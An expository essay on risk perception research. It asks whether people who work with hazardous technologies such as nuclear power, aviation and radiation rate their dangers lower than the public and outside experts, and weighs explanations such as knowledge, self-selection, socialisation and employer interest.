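# How practitioners judge the risks of their own hazardous fields

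## What studies of perceived risk measure, and whom they compare

Risk perception research is the part of psychology that studies how risky people think smoking, flying, pesticides or nuclear power are, and why their judgments differ. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, traces its beginnings in the 1970s to the dispute over nuclear power and to earlier attempts to settle such disputes by calculating risks, such as a 1965 calculation that made smoking, hour for hour, much more dangerous than living near a reactor. Such comparisons persuaded few people, presumably because the public had its own view of the risks. Siegrist and Árvai (2020), in *Risk Perception*, a review of forty years of this work, separate studies of the hazard's characteristics from studies of the person who judges it. Studies of occupation belong to the second group.

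A recurring claim is that people who work with a dangerous technology rate its dangers lower than the public does, and lower than experts outside the field. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) lists studies of toxicologists, computer scientists, nuclear scientists and others in which the experts generally saw less risk than the public. Managers in North Sea oil and gas were an exception, with ratings that resembled the public's.

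It matters who gives the rating because the people who know a technology best also chose it and earn their living from it. A reactor engineer's low rating could come from long experience with the machinery, but it could equally come from a belief, formed before entering the field, that reactors were nothing to fear, or from a financial interest. Governments also ask for advice from virologists who do gain-of-function research (here, experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful) and from staff at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the same doubt applies to their ratings.

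### Practitioners, outside experts and the public

A *practitioner* is someone whose paid work is to build, run or research the hazardous technology being judged. An *outside expert* has relevant technical training but does not work in that field. The *public* means people with no professional connection to it, preferably a representative sample. The *practitioner gap* is the average risk judgment of the public, or of outside experts, minus the practitioners' average on the same question. If the public rates a hazard's risk at 5 out of 7 and practitioners rate it at 3, the gap is 2. A negative gap means practitioners judge the risk to be higher.

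Much of the older literature compares only "experts" with "lay people", and it uses "expert" broadly. The comparison that did most to establish the difference had 15 professionals rate 30 hazards, including mountain climbing, spray cans and nuclear power. Wright and colleagues doubt that anyone could have real expertise in all of these, and Sjöberg calls the idea "simply not credible". For most of these hazards, the 15 were well-educated members of the public. A French study has the same weakness. Hygiene and safety specialists in Bordeaux ranked a wide range of risks in nearly the same order as the public did, but rated them lower. Sjöberg (1992), in *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication*, thought it unlikely that anyone was an expert on everything they rated.

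Later researchers recruited people closer to the hazard, but even these samples need sorting into practitioners and outside experts. Aquatic scientists who rate threats to lakes and rivers study the damage and do not run the factories upstream. Toxicologists may work for chemical companies or for universities. One much-cited study sampled "scientists in general", a group that includes both practitioners and outside experts for almost any hazard.

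Fromm (2005) notes in *Risk Denial and Neglect* that researchers usually identify experts by peer nomination or years of service. Years of service correlate only weakly with performance, so "practitioner" is a safer term because it describes a job without implying skill. In *Aviation Risk Perception*, Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004) distinguish novices, who have begun their training, from lay people, who have not. Novices help researchers distinguish between explanations of the gap because they have already chosen the field but have hardly worked in it.

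### What a rating records

*Perceived risk* is a person's own judgment of how dangerous something is. The usual instrument is a questionnaire on which respondents put a number against each of many hazards. In the version that the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues used, respondents first ordered the hazards by the risk of dying across American society as a whole. They then gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. The number for any hazard is therefore

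rating = 10 × (risk of the hazard ÷ risk of the least risky item),

and it depends as much on the bottom of the list as on the hazard itself. Two people who think exactly alike about nuclear power will differ tenfold if one of them believes that home appliances, at the bottom of both their lists, are a tenth as dangerous as the other believes. Fixed scales, such as 0 to 6 or 0 to 100, avoid this difficulty. Their numbers still have no unit. A 3 is not a death rate, and it means something only beside another group's answer to the same question.

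A lower average among practitioners is also a poor guide to what any one engineer believes. In the early studies, researchers averaged each hazard's ratings and explained the differences between the averages by features of the hazard, such as how new it was or how much dread it aroused. These features seemed to account for 60 per cent or more of the variation. According to Sjöberg, the figure falls to about 20 per cent when researchers analyse individual answers, because averaging cancels out the differences between people.

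A risk rating is also not a probability estimate. Technical writers commonly use "risk" to mean an expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its size. A 1 per cent chance of five deaths plus a 2 per cent chance of one death comes to 0.07 expected deaths. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* gives the example of the worst reactor meltdown that analysts normally consider, which would cause 50,000 deaths and has a probability of one in a hundred million per reactor-year. That is 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor-year. Two people can agree on these figures and still describe the risk differently, one calling it tiny because of the expected value and the other calling it terrible because 50,000 people could die.

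Most respondents have to decide for themselves which of these the researcher wants. In one of the studies in Sjöberg's 1992 report, 157 people rated 43 risks, half of them judging the risk to people in general and half the risk to themselves. In the ratings for people in general, the perceived size of a risk correlated 0.97 with its perceived probability and −0.07 with the severity of its consequences. Demands that somebody reduce the risk correlated 0.81 with consequences and only 0.17 with size. These are correlations between averages, so they have the weakness just described. But they suggest that a practitioner who gives a hazard a low risk rating may be judging mainly its probability, and could still want a great deal spent on preventing it.

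The answer also depends on whose risk the question concerns. *Personal risk* is the risk to the respondent, and *general risk* is the risk to people in general. Sjöberg randomly divided 395 people into groups that judged the same hazards for different targets, such as themselves, their family and friends, or Swedes in general. Alcohol ranked highest among the risks to people in general and lowest among the risks to oneself. When the question named no target, people answered as if it concerned general risk. People usually rate personal risk lower than general risk, but not always. Drottz-Sjöberg (2000) reports in *Exposure to Risk and Trust in Information* that Swedish hunting families in an area with heavy fallout from the Chernobyl reactor accident rated the risk of injury from it at 3.20 for themselves and 2.67 for people in general, on a scale from 0 to 6. A survey that asks plant workers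 about their own safety and the public about the country's therefore cannot show a gap between the two groups' judgments, because it asks them different questions.

Finally, rating a risk as low is different from being willing to live with it. Sjöberg argues that people accept activities that may bring harm, rather than the risks themselves. Fromm gives the example of a house owner who knows that a fire would ruin him but tolerates the risk and goes without insurance. Practitioners can do the same. Swedish taxi drivers rated their personal risk of a traffic accident at 3.85 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.29 in a national sample, but they kept driving taxis.

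### Proposed causes of the gap

The obvious explanation for practitioners' lower ratings is that they know more, and the risks are smaller than the public supposes. If so, outside experts with the same training should agree with practitioners, and better-informed people within each group should give lower ratings. That second tendency is weak in the general population, where Sjöberg puts the correlation between tested knowledge and perceived risk at about −0.2, which accounts for some 4 per cent of the variation. Practitioners also need feedback to learn from. Weather forecasters soon find out whether it rained, and their stated probabilities match events closely, but Wright and colleagues point out that there may be no feedback at all for major nuclear accidents. Thomson and colleagues are more hopeful, because published accident investigations can provide some of that feedback and the chance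 of, say, a hydraulic failure changes little over the years.

*Familiarity* is long acquaintance with a hazard, and *habituation* is the fading of concern after repeated exposure without harm. If either explains the gap, it should be small among new staff, grow with years of uneventful service and narrow after an accident. Fromm describes a plausible mechanism, which is that people tend to think that what has not happened to them so far is less likely to happen in future. But exposure does not always reduce concern. Hunting families in the Gävle area, who had the heaviest fallout, rated their personal risk from Chernobyl about twice as high as families in the least contaminated areas did (3.20 against 1.64). Unlike someone who takes a job at a reactor, they had not chosen their exposure and could do little about it.

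That difference points to *perceived control*, the belief that one's own skill or procedures can prevent the harm. People rate the risk of injury in a car lower when they imagine driving than when they imagine being a passenger. If perceived control lowers practitioners' ratings, the gap should be widest for hazards they handle themselves and narrower for a similar plant that strangers run. Dangerous work does not always bring this sense of control. In a study that Fromm summarises, skydivers were optimistic about their own risk compared with other people's, while firefighters were realistic and soldiers pessimistic.

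These causes all operate after a person starts work, whereas *self-selection* operates before. People who already see less danger, or mind it less, are likelier to enter the field, so the gap should exist on the first day. Sjöberg describes a group of Swedish students aged 18 and 19 in which those on science and technology courses worried much less about nuclear technology than the others did, before they had any expert knowledge of it. A related process, *selective exit*, is harder to spot. If the more worried staff resign, average worry among those who remain falls each year although no one has changed their mind, and a single survey will show the same pattern that habituation would produce.

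*Workplace socialisation* is a change of view after people enter a field, through training, colleagues and the employer's culture. Life insurance underwriters, for example, decide what risk an applicant presents. Their trainers mark juniors by how closely their judgments match those of senior colleagues, so agreement becomes the measure of accuracy. If socialisation matters, newcomers' views should move towards those of their own workplace, and should diverge between workplaces with different cultures.

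Practitioners may also play down a danger, knowingly or not, because their income or their employer's standing depends on it. A possible sign of this *employer interest* is an *affiliation effect*, in which risk judgments within a profession vary with type of employer. Bostrom (1997), in *Risk Perceptions*, cites a finding that university scientists tended to see more risk in nuclear power and radioactive waste than scientists who worked as business consultants. An affiliation effect does not prove that interest shaped the judgments, since scientists may choose employers that suit views they already hold. Sjöberg's distinction between "promoters" of a technology and "protectors" of the people it may harm suggests that people's roles, as well as their pay, may affect their risk judgments.

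The last possible explanation for the gap is that practitioners and the public mean different things by "risk". Practitioners may answer with expected losses in mind and the public with the worst case, and people who define risk by its consequences do give higher ratings than people who stress probability. If so, the gap should shrink when people are asked for the chance of a particular event within a given period, and persist or even widen when they are asked only about "risk".

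These causes can operate together, and several of them can produce the same results in a single survey. One pattern helps a little to distinguish them. Swedish nuclear experts rated the risk of nuclear power far lower than the public did, but they rated radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, about the same. Food experts differed from the public only on the risks they were responsible for. A generally calm temperament would have lowered all the experts' ratings, and general knowledge of radiation would presumably have lowered the nuclear experts' rating of radon too. Fromm takes this pattern as a hint that responsibility for a hazard matters more than knowledge of it.

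### Why the samples must match

Before attributing a gap in perceived risk to occupation, a researcher has to rule out other differences between practitioners and the public. Sjoberg (1996), in *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, reports that women worry more than men about most risks, especially risks to people in general, and that people with lower incomes and less education tend to give higher ratings. Practitioners of hazardous technologies are disproportionately male, well educated and well paid. Bostrom cites evidence that, within the professions, women and younger scientists favoured more cautious assumptions for policy purposes than their colleagues did.

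Expert and lay samples can differ greatly in sex, age and education. In a Dutch comparison of views on the millennium bug, the fault that many feared would disable computers on 1 January 2000, 93 per cent of the experts were men, against 63 per cent of the lay sample. The experts were on average ten years younger, and 88 per cent of them were highly educated, against 41 per cent of the lay sample. If, for illustration, men in every occupation rated a hazard 3 and women rated it 4, the experts would average 3.07 and the lay sample 3.37, a gap of 0.3 due entirely to the sex ratio. Rowe and Wright (2001) found confounding of this sort when they reviewed nine expert-public comparisons in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*.

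Computer experts of that period were typically young, educated men, so a public sample matched to them on age, sex and education no longer represents the public. Education is especially hard to match on because it is partly how people become practitioners. If the match is close enough, the comparison group turns into outside experts, so the study is not comparing practitioners with the public.

Thomson and colleagues made about as clean a comparison as is usual. They asked 36 experienced helicopter pilots, who averaged 2,412 flying hours, and 28 trainees, who averaged 55, to rate 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy, though the pilots were about eleven years older. The trainees gave significantly higher ratings to five incidents, and the groups did not differ reliably on the other eight. Trainees rated electrical failure 49.8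 on average, and pilots rated it 29.6. The spread within each group was about as large as that difference, so if the ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen pilot would rate electrical failure above a randomly chosen trainee about one time in four.

Both groups had chosen to fly, so self-selection into aviation cannot easily explain the difference, although differences in age or in who gave up flying might. The pilots' ratings also tracked the true frequency of the incidents more closely, and four of the five incidents they rated lower were among the rarest, so their lower ratings were probably partly justified. But the pilots with more flying hours also chose the riskier course more often in hypothetical flight scenarios, which Thomson and colleagues thought might be overconfidence.

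## The Oregon studies: what experts and the public mean by risk

The idea that experts and the public disagree because they mean different things by "risk" comes mainly from a group of psychologists in Eugene, Oregon. *Rating the risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared how four groups of Americans rated the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Three of the groups were lay people: members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation; university students; and members of the Active Club, a community-service organisation of business and professional people. The fourth was the 15 risk professionals whose breadth of expertise later critics doubted. All four groups used the scale that starts at 10 for the least risky item.

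### Ratings and death statistics

| Group | Rank of nuclear power among 30 hazards | Correlation of risk ratings with annual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 1 | 0.62 |
| Students | 1 | 0.50 |
| Active Club | 8 | 0.56 |
| Experts | 20 | 0.92 |

All three lay groups thought motorcycles, other motor vehicles and handguns very risky, and vaccinations, home appliances, power mowers and football fairly safe. But the Active Club saw much less danger in pesticides and spray cans than the other two groups did, and it ranked nuclear power lower, somewhat closer to the experts' ranking. The experts thought electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier than the lay groups did, and nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing much less risky.

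To find out what the ratings meant, the Oregon group collected the best available estimates of annual deaths, which existed for 25 of the 30 items. Some were counts of known victims, as for handguns and commercial aviation. Others, including the figure for nuclear power, were calculations about processes that nobody fully understood. The lay ratings followed these estimates only loosely, but the experts' average ratings followed them so closely that the researchers thought the experts were treating risk and annual deaths as the same thing.

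Lay people might still have judged risk by deaths but got the numbers wrong, so the researchers asked them how many people each item killed in an ordinary year, and how many times more it would kill in an unusually disastrous one. Their estimates for nuclear power in an ordinary year were the lowest for any of the 30 items. For a disastrous year, almost 40 per cent expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and more than 25 per cent expected 100,000 or more. The researchers concluded in *Rating the Risks* that this potential for disaster explained much or all of the mismatch over nuclear power. It explained less about the other items, because few of them could cause a disaster.

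All four groups also scored the 30 items on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and how much dread it arouses. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad extreme on all nine. X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, seemed more voluntary, more familiar and less dreadful. Dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years together predicted the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly. The experts scored the nine characteristics much as the lay groups did, but their risk ratings were unrelated to any of them. They apparently agreed that nuclear power was dreaded and hard to control, but did not take this into account when they rated its risk.

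*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) added unfairness to the list of things that death statistics omit. People care whether those who bear a risk also get the benefits, whether it threatens future generations and how easily somebody could reduce it. By 1985 the group attributed the whole difference between experts and lay people to the fact that most experts "equate risk with something akin to yearly fatalities". This explanation was still current in 2025, when a speaker on a University of Stavanger podcast said that experts often restrict risk to probabilities, expected values and historical data, while lay judgments may include uncertainties that those figures leave out.

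### Two people who agree on the facts

To illustrate the explanation with invented numbers, suppose motorcycling kills 100 riders in a region every year. A chemical plant in the same region has a one in a thousand chance each year of an accident that would kill 50,000 people, and otherwise harms nobody. Its expected toll is 50,000 ÷ 1,000 = 50 deaths a year. An engineer at the plant and a woman who lives beside it both accept these figures.

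The engineer measures risk by expected deaths, so motorcycling is twice as risky as the plant. On the Oregon scale he gives the plant a 10 and motorcycling a 20. His neighbour counts a death in a catastrophe as three times as bad as a single death, because 50,000 deaths at once would destroy the town. She also doubles the weight of any death among people who never agreed to run the risk. Her sums are

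plant: 50 × 3 × 2 = 300

motorcycling: 100 × 1 × 1 = 100

She gives motorcycling a 10 and the plant a 30. If a researcher asked how many people the plant kills in an average year, both raters would answer 50. Neither lacks information, so better information would not bring their ratings together.

The dispute over nuclear power was only partly about the definition of risk. The Reactor Safety Study, a large American risk assessment of the 1970s, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year with 100 reactors running. Almost two in five of the lay respondents expected at least three times as many deaths in a disastrous year. Some of them may have included later cancers, which the figure of 3,300 leaves out. Even so, people who expect 100,000 deaths and people who expect 3,300 disagree about what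 would happen, as well as about how much it would matter. According to Slovic and colleagues, opponents of nuclear power also thought a serious reactor accident was likely within their lifetimes, while the industry thought one extremely unlikely. Different definitions of risk explain why people who thought reactors killed few in an ordinary year could still rank them as the greatest risk, but not why the two sides expected such different disasters.

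Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed the Oregon data and found that lay and expert definitions overlapped more than the slogan about yearly fatalities implies. Expected deaths affected risk ratings, but so did catastrophic potential, the immediacy of the harm, its effects on future generations and the benefits that people saw for individuals. Practitioners get a salary and often a vocation from the hazard they are rating. If larger benefits go with lower risk ratings, as seems likely, a reactor engineer could share the public's definition of risk and still give a lower number.

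### Objections to the Oregon inference

The correlations in the table depend partly on how each group understood the task. The researchers asked people to judge "risk" and then compared their answers with death statistics, without telling the lay groups that deaths were the standard. Wright and colleagues point out that this may have limited how high the lay groups could score. A League member who knew the death rates perfectly but counted dread as part of risk would have looked badly informed.

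For nuclear power, the comparison was also circular. The researchers had no count of victims, so they compared the experts' ratings with a death toll that other experts had calculated. Agreement between the two shows that the raters accepted the profession's calculations, but not that those calculations were correct.

The Oregon experts gave higher risk ratings than each of the three lay groups to 26 of the 30 items. This is probably partly an effect of the scale, since the experts spread their answers over a much wider range above the fixed 10. Still, the best-known comparison of experts with the public is a poor example of experts playing down danger. The experts did *rank* nuclear power and a few other hazards lower than the public did, but most of them presumably did not work with those hazards.

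Rowe and Wright reviewed nine studies, seven of which, including the Oregon study, had reported substantial differences between experts and the public. The two exceptions were the North Sea study and one in which undergraduates rated the political riskiness of countries much as professional analysts did. Rowe and Wright nevertheless found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately than the public.

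They doubted the first point because none of the studies had matched its experts and lay people on age, sex, education or culture, and several gave few or no details of who had taken part. This criticism is fair, but the differences in ratings exist whatever caused them. There was little evidence on the second point, since only the Oregon study, of the nine, had compared the experts' and the public's ratings with death statistics.

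Sjöberg disputed the claim that expert judgment is simple, using the words "urban legend" in the subtitle of a 2002 paper, *The Allegedly Simple Structure of Experts' Risk Perception*. According to *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts*, a summary by CARISMAND, a European project on culture and disasters, he found that the same dimensions seem to explain risk perception in both groups. On this view, experts also respond to features such as dread, and the Oregon result came from a small and unusual sample.

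Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, extended the criticism to the Oregon account of the public. Researchers had confirmed that account many times, but he thought the repetitions added nothing to its validity because almost all of them used the same misleading method. He argued that in better analyses, a hazard's novelty has little weight and dread has little explanatory power. In his summary, experts show the same structure and level of risk perception as the public, except that they judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller.

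This exception is hard to explain by a difference in definitions, because people should apply the same definition of risk to every hazard. An engineer who counts only expected deaths would do so for pesticides and air travel as well as for reactors, and would give a lower rating than the public to every hazard that frightens people but kills few. If the engineer gives a lower rating only to reactors, responsibility for them is a better explanation. The best-known example, the Swedish nuclear experts who rated radon as high as the public did, is weaker evidence for this. Radon is natural and arouses little dread, so someone who counted only deaths and someone who also counted dread might well give it the same rating. A better test would be to have reactor engineers rate a dreaded technology that they have nothing to do with.

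The study of helicopter pilots by Thomson and colleagues provides some evidence about what practitioners count as risk. The experienced pilots' risk ratings correlated only 0.29, on average, with how often the incidents happened. They gave a broken tail rotor shaft, which made up 3.7 per cent of incidents, an average rating of 81.3 out of 100, but gave a drop in engine power, which was three times as common, only 58.5. With frequency held constant, their ratings rose with their estimates of how likely the incident was to injure or kill someone, with an average correlation of 0.43. So the pilots were combining probability with consequences. That is compatible with a definition of risk based on expected harm, but it rules out the idea that practitioners rate risk by frequency alone.

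### How accurate are the experts?

If experts and the public mean the same thing by a question, their answers can be compared for accuracy. The Oregon group had begun with lay people. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) told students and League members that about 50,000 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents each year, and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. The respondents usually knew which causes were common and which were rare, but they overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. They put deaths from tornadoes at 564 a year and deaths from heart disease at 23,599, a ratio of about 42 to 1. According to the statistics, the figures were 99 and 738,000, a ratio of nearly 7,500 to 1.

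Some errors concerned particular causes of death. People thought that homicide killed nearly four times as many Americans as diabetes, when it killed about half as many. Two newspapers on opposite coasts often reported homicides and almost never reported diabetes, and the number of deaths they reported from each cause correlated about 0.70 with people's estimates. Slovic and colleagues cautioned that the influence could also run the other way, since newspapers may print what readers already think important.

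A respondent's accuracy varies with how the question is asked. When researchers asked directly for the death rate from influenza, people gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. When researchers said that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many die, the average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. The true rate was about 1 per 100,000. If a survey put the first question to the public and the second to practitioners, it could find a sixtyfold gap between two groups with identical beliefs.

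The psychologist James Shanteau, commenting on the 1978 study, suggested repeating it with people who deal with causes of death professionally, such as life insurance analysts. Nobody did so for more than twenty years. Then *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) compared life insurance underwriters of varying experience with university students. Unlike the 15 Oregon experts, the underwriters all did the same job, which included judging risks to life.

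For a range of life-threatening events, the participants estimated both the chance of dying from the event and the chance of dying *given* that the event happens to someone. If 1,000 people in a million catch a disease in a year and 100 of them die, the first figure is 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0001 and the second is 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1. The chief underwriter said the second captured the essence of his daily work. Participants gave both kinds of estimate directly, as single figures, and also by comparing pairs of events and saying how many times deadlier one was than the other.

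Both groups put the events in roughly the right order but overestimated the chances. Their overestimates of the chance of dying from an event were almost uniform across hazards. The students were no worse than the underwriters on either kind of direct estimate. The underwriters did better when comparing pairs of events. Their estimates were significantly closer to the true ratios, but their lead in picking the deadlier event was not statistically significant. Both groups also compressed the ratios, as the League members and students had done in 1978.

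Underwriters are outside experts rather than practitioners, because they neither build nor run the things that cause the deaths they insure against. They have no plant to defend and no stake in thinking a cause of death rare, so the study comes close to testing the effect of professional knowledge alone. The underwriters judged the relative frequencies of causes of death slightly better than the students did, but their estimates were not consistently lower. If practitioners in other fields give ratings far below the public's, this result is evidence against attributing the whole difference to knowledge. However, it is one study of one profession, and students are a narrow sample of the public.

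The helicopter pilots had a clearer advantage over the trainees, whose ratings had an average correlation of −0.04 with the frequency of incidents. Thomson and colleagues suggest that the trainees' instructors may be partly responsible, because they discuss rare and common causes of accidents at similar length, which would make the rare ones seem more likely than they are. The pilots' experience may then have corrected this impression.

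### When a low rating deserves belief

The difference between the underwriters and the pilots fits a pattern that Bolger and Wright found in a 1994 review of studies of expert judgment in many fields. Experts performed well in six and poorly in nine. According to Wright and colleagues, experts judge well only if the task resembles what they do at work and the work gives them data and prompt feedback to learn from. Underwriters meet the first condition but largely fail the second, because someone who writes a 25-year policy may have to wait 20 years for the death that shows the judgment was poor.

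People with long experience and plenty of feedback do not always learn from it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet in one study they were no better than lay people at judging how often certain hands occur, probably because they had no reason to pay attention. Feedback can also mislead. A waiter who expects a bad tip from a table, and so serves it badly, will usually get one. People who run hazardous plants have a similar problem. They repair what they think is dangerous, so they do not find out what would have happened otherwise.

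Experts find it even harder to judge what they have overlooked. In one experiment the Oregon group showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked what share of failures each reason caused. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience put 6 per cent under "all other problems". A second group of mechanics saw the diagram without three of its six named branches. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have put about 44 per cent under "other", but they put 21.5. Ordinary people who saw the same reduced diagram put 14 per cent where they should have put 47. The mechanics did better, but their figure was still only about half what it should have been, even though customers come back when a mechanic's diagnosis is wrong.

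Civil engineers were similarly overconfident. Seven internationally known specialists predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the true height. None of the ranges did. If their ranges had been as reliable as they thought, and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

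Major nuclear accidents are too rare to correct overconfidence of this kind. The physicist John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, argued in 1976 that the chance of a serious error in a safety analysis is far greater than the tiny accident probabilities that the analysis produces. Suppose that analysts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million per year, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that they have missed something which makes it one in a thousand. The overall chance is then

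0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

which is about eleven times the published figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. An official review of the Reactor Safety Study reached a related verdict in 1978. It was "certain" that the study had understated its margins of error, but could not say by how much. Examples of such errors already existed. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a single fire had damaged all five emergency cooling systems, because the cables that controlled them ran too close together.

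The public's higher ratings may still be wrong. Holdren's argument gives someone who trusted the calculation a reason to raise their estimate, but it doesn't support any particular higher number, and vivid images of disaster can push lay estimates well above what the evidence supports. A practitioner's low rating is good evidence of low risk when the event happens often, the practitioner hears about the outcomes, and the rating is close to the recorded frequency. The helicopter pilots nearly meet these conditions for mechanical failures and bird strikes. A reactor engineer's low rating for a core meltdown mostly repeats the safety analysis, so its accuracy depends on that analysis rather than on the engineer's years at the plant.

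An accident does not necessarily settle disagreements about risk. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Slovic and colleagues observed that some people took the accident as proof that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others took it as confirmation that the safety and containment systems worked.

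## Nuclear power plant staff in Sweden and Finland

Nuclear power plant workers face radiation risks from routine work and from serious accidents, which would also threaten everybody living nearby. Personal meters record their routine doses, so a worker who thinks that risk is low can point to a dose record. Workers have no such record for the risk of a serious accident, and nearly all of them will retire without having seen one. The two main surveys of plant staff, one Swedish and one Finnish, date from the early 1990s and did not cover the two risks equally.

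### Radiation on the job at two Swedish plants

Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg (1991), in *Knowledge and Risk Perception Among Nuclear Power Plant Employees*, questioned 236 people from ten occupational groups at two plants. On average, they placed the radiation risks of their jobs about in the middle of a list of risks. Because they were judging their own personal risk, the result cannot show a practitioner gap. It is weak evidence against the idea that daily exposure makes people stop noticing a hazard, since staff who had stopped noticing radiation would presumably have placed it near the bottom. However, its position also depends on which other risks were on the list.

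Most participants were satisfied with the safety measures at work. Those who were not were mostly temporary workers hired by outside contractors. These workers may have had worse conditions, since plants bring in much of their temporary labour for maintenance shutdowns, when the work takes people close to radioactive equipment. They also have less time to learn a plant's procedures and less say in them, and many have not chosen a career in nuclear power. If the temporary workers were dissatisfied because they did the dirtier work, both they and the permanent staff may have described their own conditions accurately. But the difference may instead have come from having a stake in the plant, which could have kept the permanent staff content.

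The survey was small for comparisons of this kind, with 236 people in ten groups, or about 24 per group. If answers on a seven-point scale had a typical standard deviation of 1.5, the average for a group of 24 would be uncertain by about 0.6 points either way.

General anxiety did not correlate with perceived risk, so the staff who saw little danger were not simply calmer people. Job satisfaction was more closely related to conventional dangers at work than to nuclear ones. Staff who stressed consequences when defining "risk" gave higher ratings than the others. People in the same industry evidently did not all define risk the same way, although the Oregon researchers had attributed experts' low ratings to a shared definition.

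### Ordinary dangers and serious accidents at a Finnish plant

Kivimäki and Kalimo (1993), in *Risk Perception Among Nuclear Power Plant Personnel*, asked 428 employees of one plant questions from earlier surveys of the public and of workers in other industries. Reusing the questions makes this the more useful of the two surveys for comparing staff with other groups. The staff did not see hazards at work as a sizable problem, and they rated the overall risk of their work no higher than employees of other industrial companies rated theirs. But they thought nuclear plants were safer, and a serious accident less likely, than the public did.

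| Survey and question | Whose risk | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden: radiation on the job | The worker's | Other risks on the same list | About average |
| Finland: overall risk at work | The worker's | Staff of other industrial companies | No higher |
| Finland: safety of nuclear plants | Mainly society's | The public | Safer |
| Finland: chance of a serious accident | Society's and the worker's | The public | Less likely |

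The Finnish staff resembled other industrial workers in how they judged their own safety, but they differed from the public in how they judged the danger to society. Different meanings of "risk" cannot easily explain the whole difference, because one question was only about how likely a serious accident was, and the staff and the public apparently disagreed about that too. "Serious accident" is ambiguous, though. A worker may take it to mean a melted core, while someone living nearby may include any leak that reaches the news.

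The comparison has other weaknesses. The public's answers came from earlier surveys, so a change of mood between the dates could explain part of the difference. Plant workers are also mostly men, who usually give lower risk ratings than women.

Agreement within a plant also doesn't show that its staff are right about accidents. Sjöberg describes an exercise in which separate teams of experts estimated the probability of a failure in a nuclear power plant. Their first estimates differed by a factor of up to 50. The estimates converged once the teams learned of one another's figures and analyses, perhaps because they corrected each other's mistakes or because no team wanted to be the outlier. Colleagues who work together for years have far more opportunity to correct each other and to conform.

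### Better informed, or reassured by training?

In the Swedish survey, people who knew less about radiation and its dangers saw it as a greater risk in their jobs. This suggests that knowledge corrects exaggerated fears. A worker who knows how doses are measured, and how a year's dose at the plant compares with the dose from natural sources, has good reason to worry less than one who only knows that radiation causes cancer.

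Plant staff learn much of what they know about radiation from their employer. A course that explains dose limits probably also presents them as safe, so a worker who remembers the limits may also have absorbed the reassurance. A knowledge test cannot separate knowledge of the limits from trust in them. Knowledge also varies with occupation. A radiation protection specialist would score higher than a cleaner, and may also spend less time beside contaminated pipes. The specialist's lower rating of personal risk could then be accurate because of lower exposure, regardless of the test score.

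One finding from the general population slightly favours the first reading. Sjöberg reports that the weak link between knowledge and lower perceived risk disappears when people rate their own knowledge instead of taking a test. If reassurance alone explained the link, people who merely felt well informed should also have perceived less risk. A sharper test would also ask plant staff about unwelcome facts, such as the highest doses contractors have received or the number of recent near misses. If staff who knew those facts also gave lower risk ratings, something other than the facts would be lowering the ratings.

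Evidence from industrial radiographers suggests that greater knowledge of radiation risk does not always go with lower perceived risk. Radiographers use X-rays or radioactive sources to look for hidden flaws in welds and castings, and they risk high doses if something goes wrong. *Risk perception by industrial radiographers* (2001) compares 45 of them in Hungary with 29 in Britain. The Hungarians who knew more about radiation risk rated their personal risk lower, as in the Swedish plants, but the British who knew more rated theirs higher.

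The two groups should have agreed if knowledge simply corrected an exaggerated fear. They had similar demographic profiles, but the Hungarians had poorer living conditions and more emotional distress, which may have raised the ratings of the less informed. The difference may also be due to chance. In a group of 29, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so a modest link in either direction would be hard to tell from noise.

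Across all the listed hazards, the radiographers' average ratings did not differ significantly from those of 1,461 British citizens. The radiographers thought most radiation risks were small, but they saw a large personal risk in East European nuclear power plants. They are practitioners with their own radiation sources, but at most outside experts on reactors. Their answers would fit the theory of perceived control, since they handle their sources themselves while strangers run the reactors, but the answers could equally be a reasonable reaction to Chernobyl.

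### Commitment to the employer

The Finnish survey also measured organisational commitment, which is roughly how far employees accept their employer's goals and values and want to stay. According to *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel*, staff who thought a serious accident more likely were less committed. Their attitudes to risk did not explain differences in well-being.

Employer interest would produce this kind of result if loyal staff talked themselves into believing the plant was safe. But the same result would also appear if loyalty had no effect on judgment and people who thought the plant dangerous lost their attachment to it. The result was statistically significant, but in a sample of 428, significance requires a correlation of only about 0.1.

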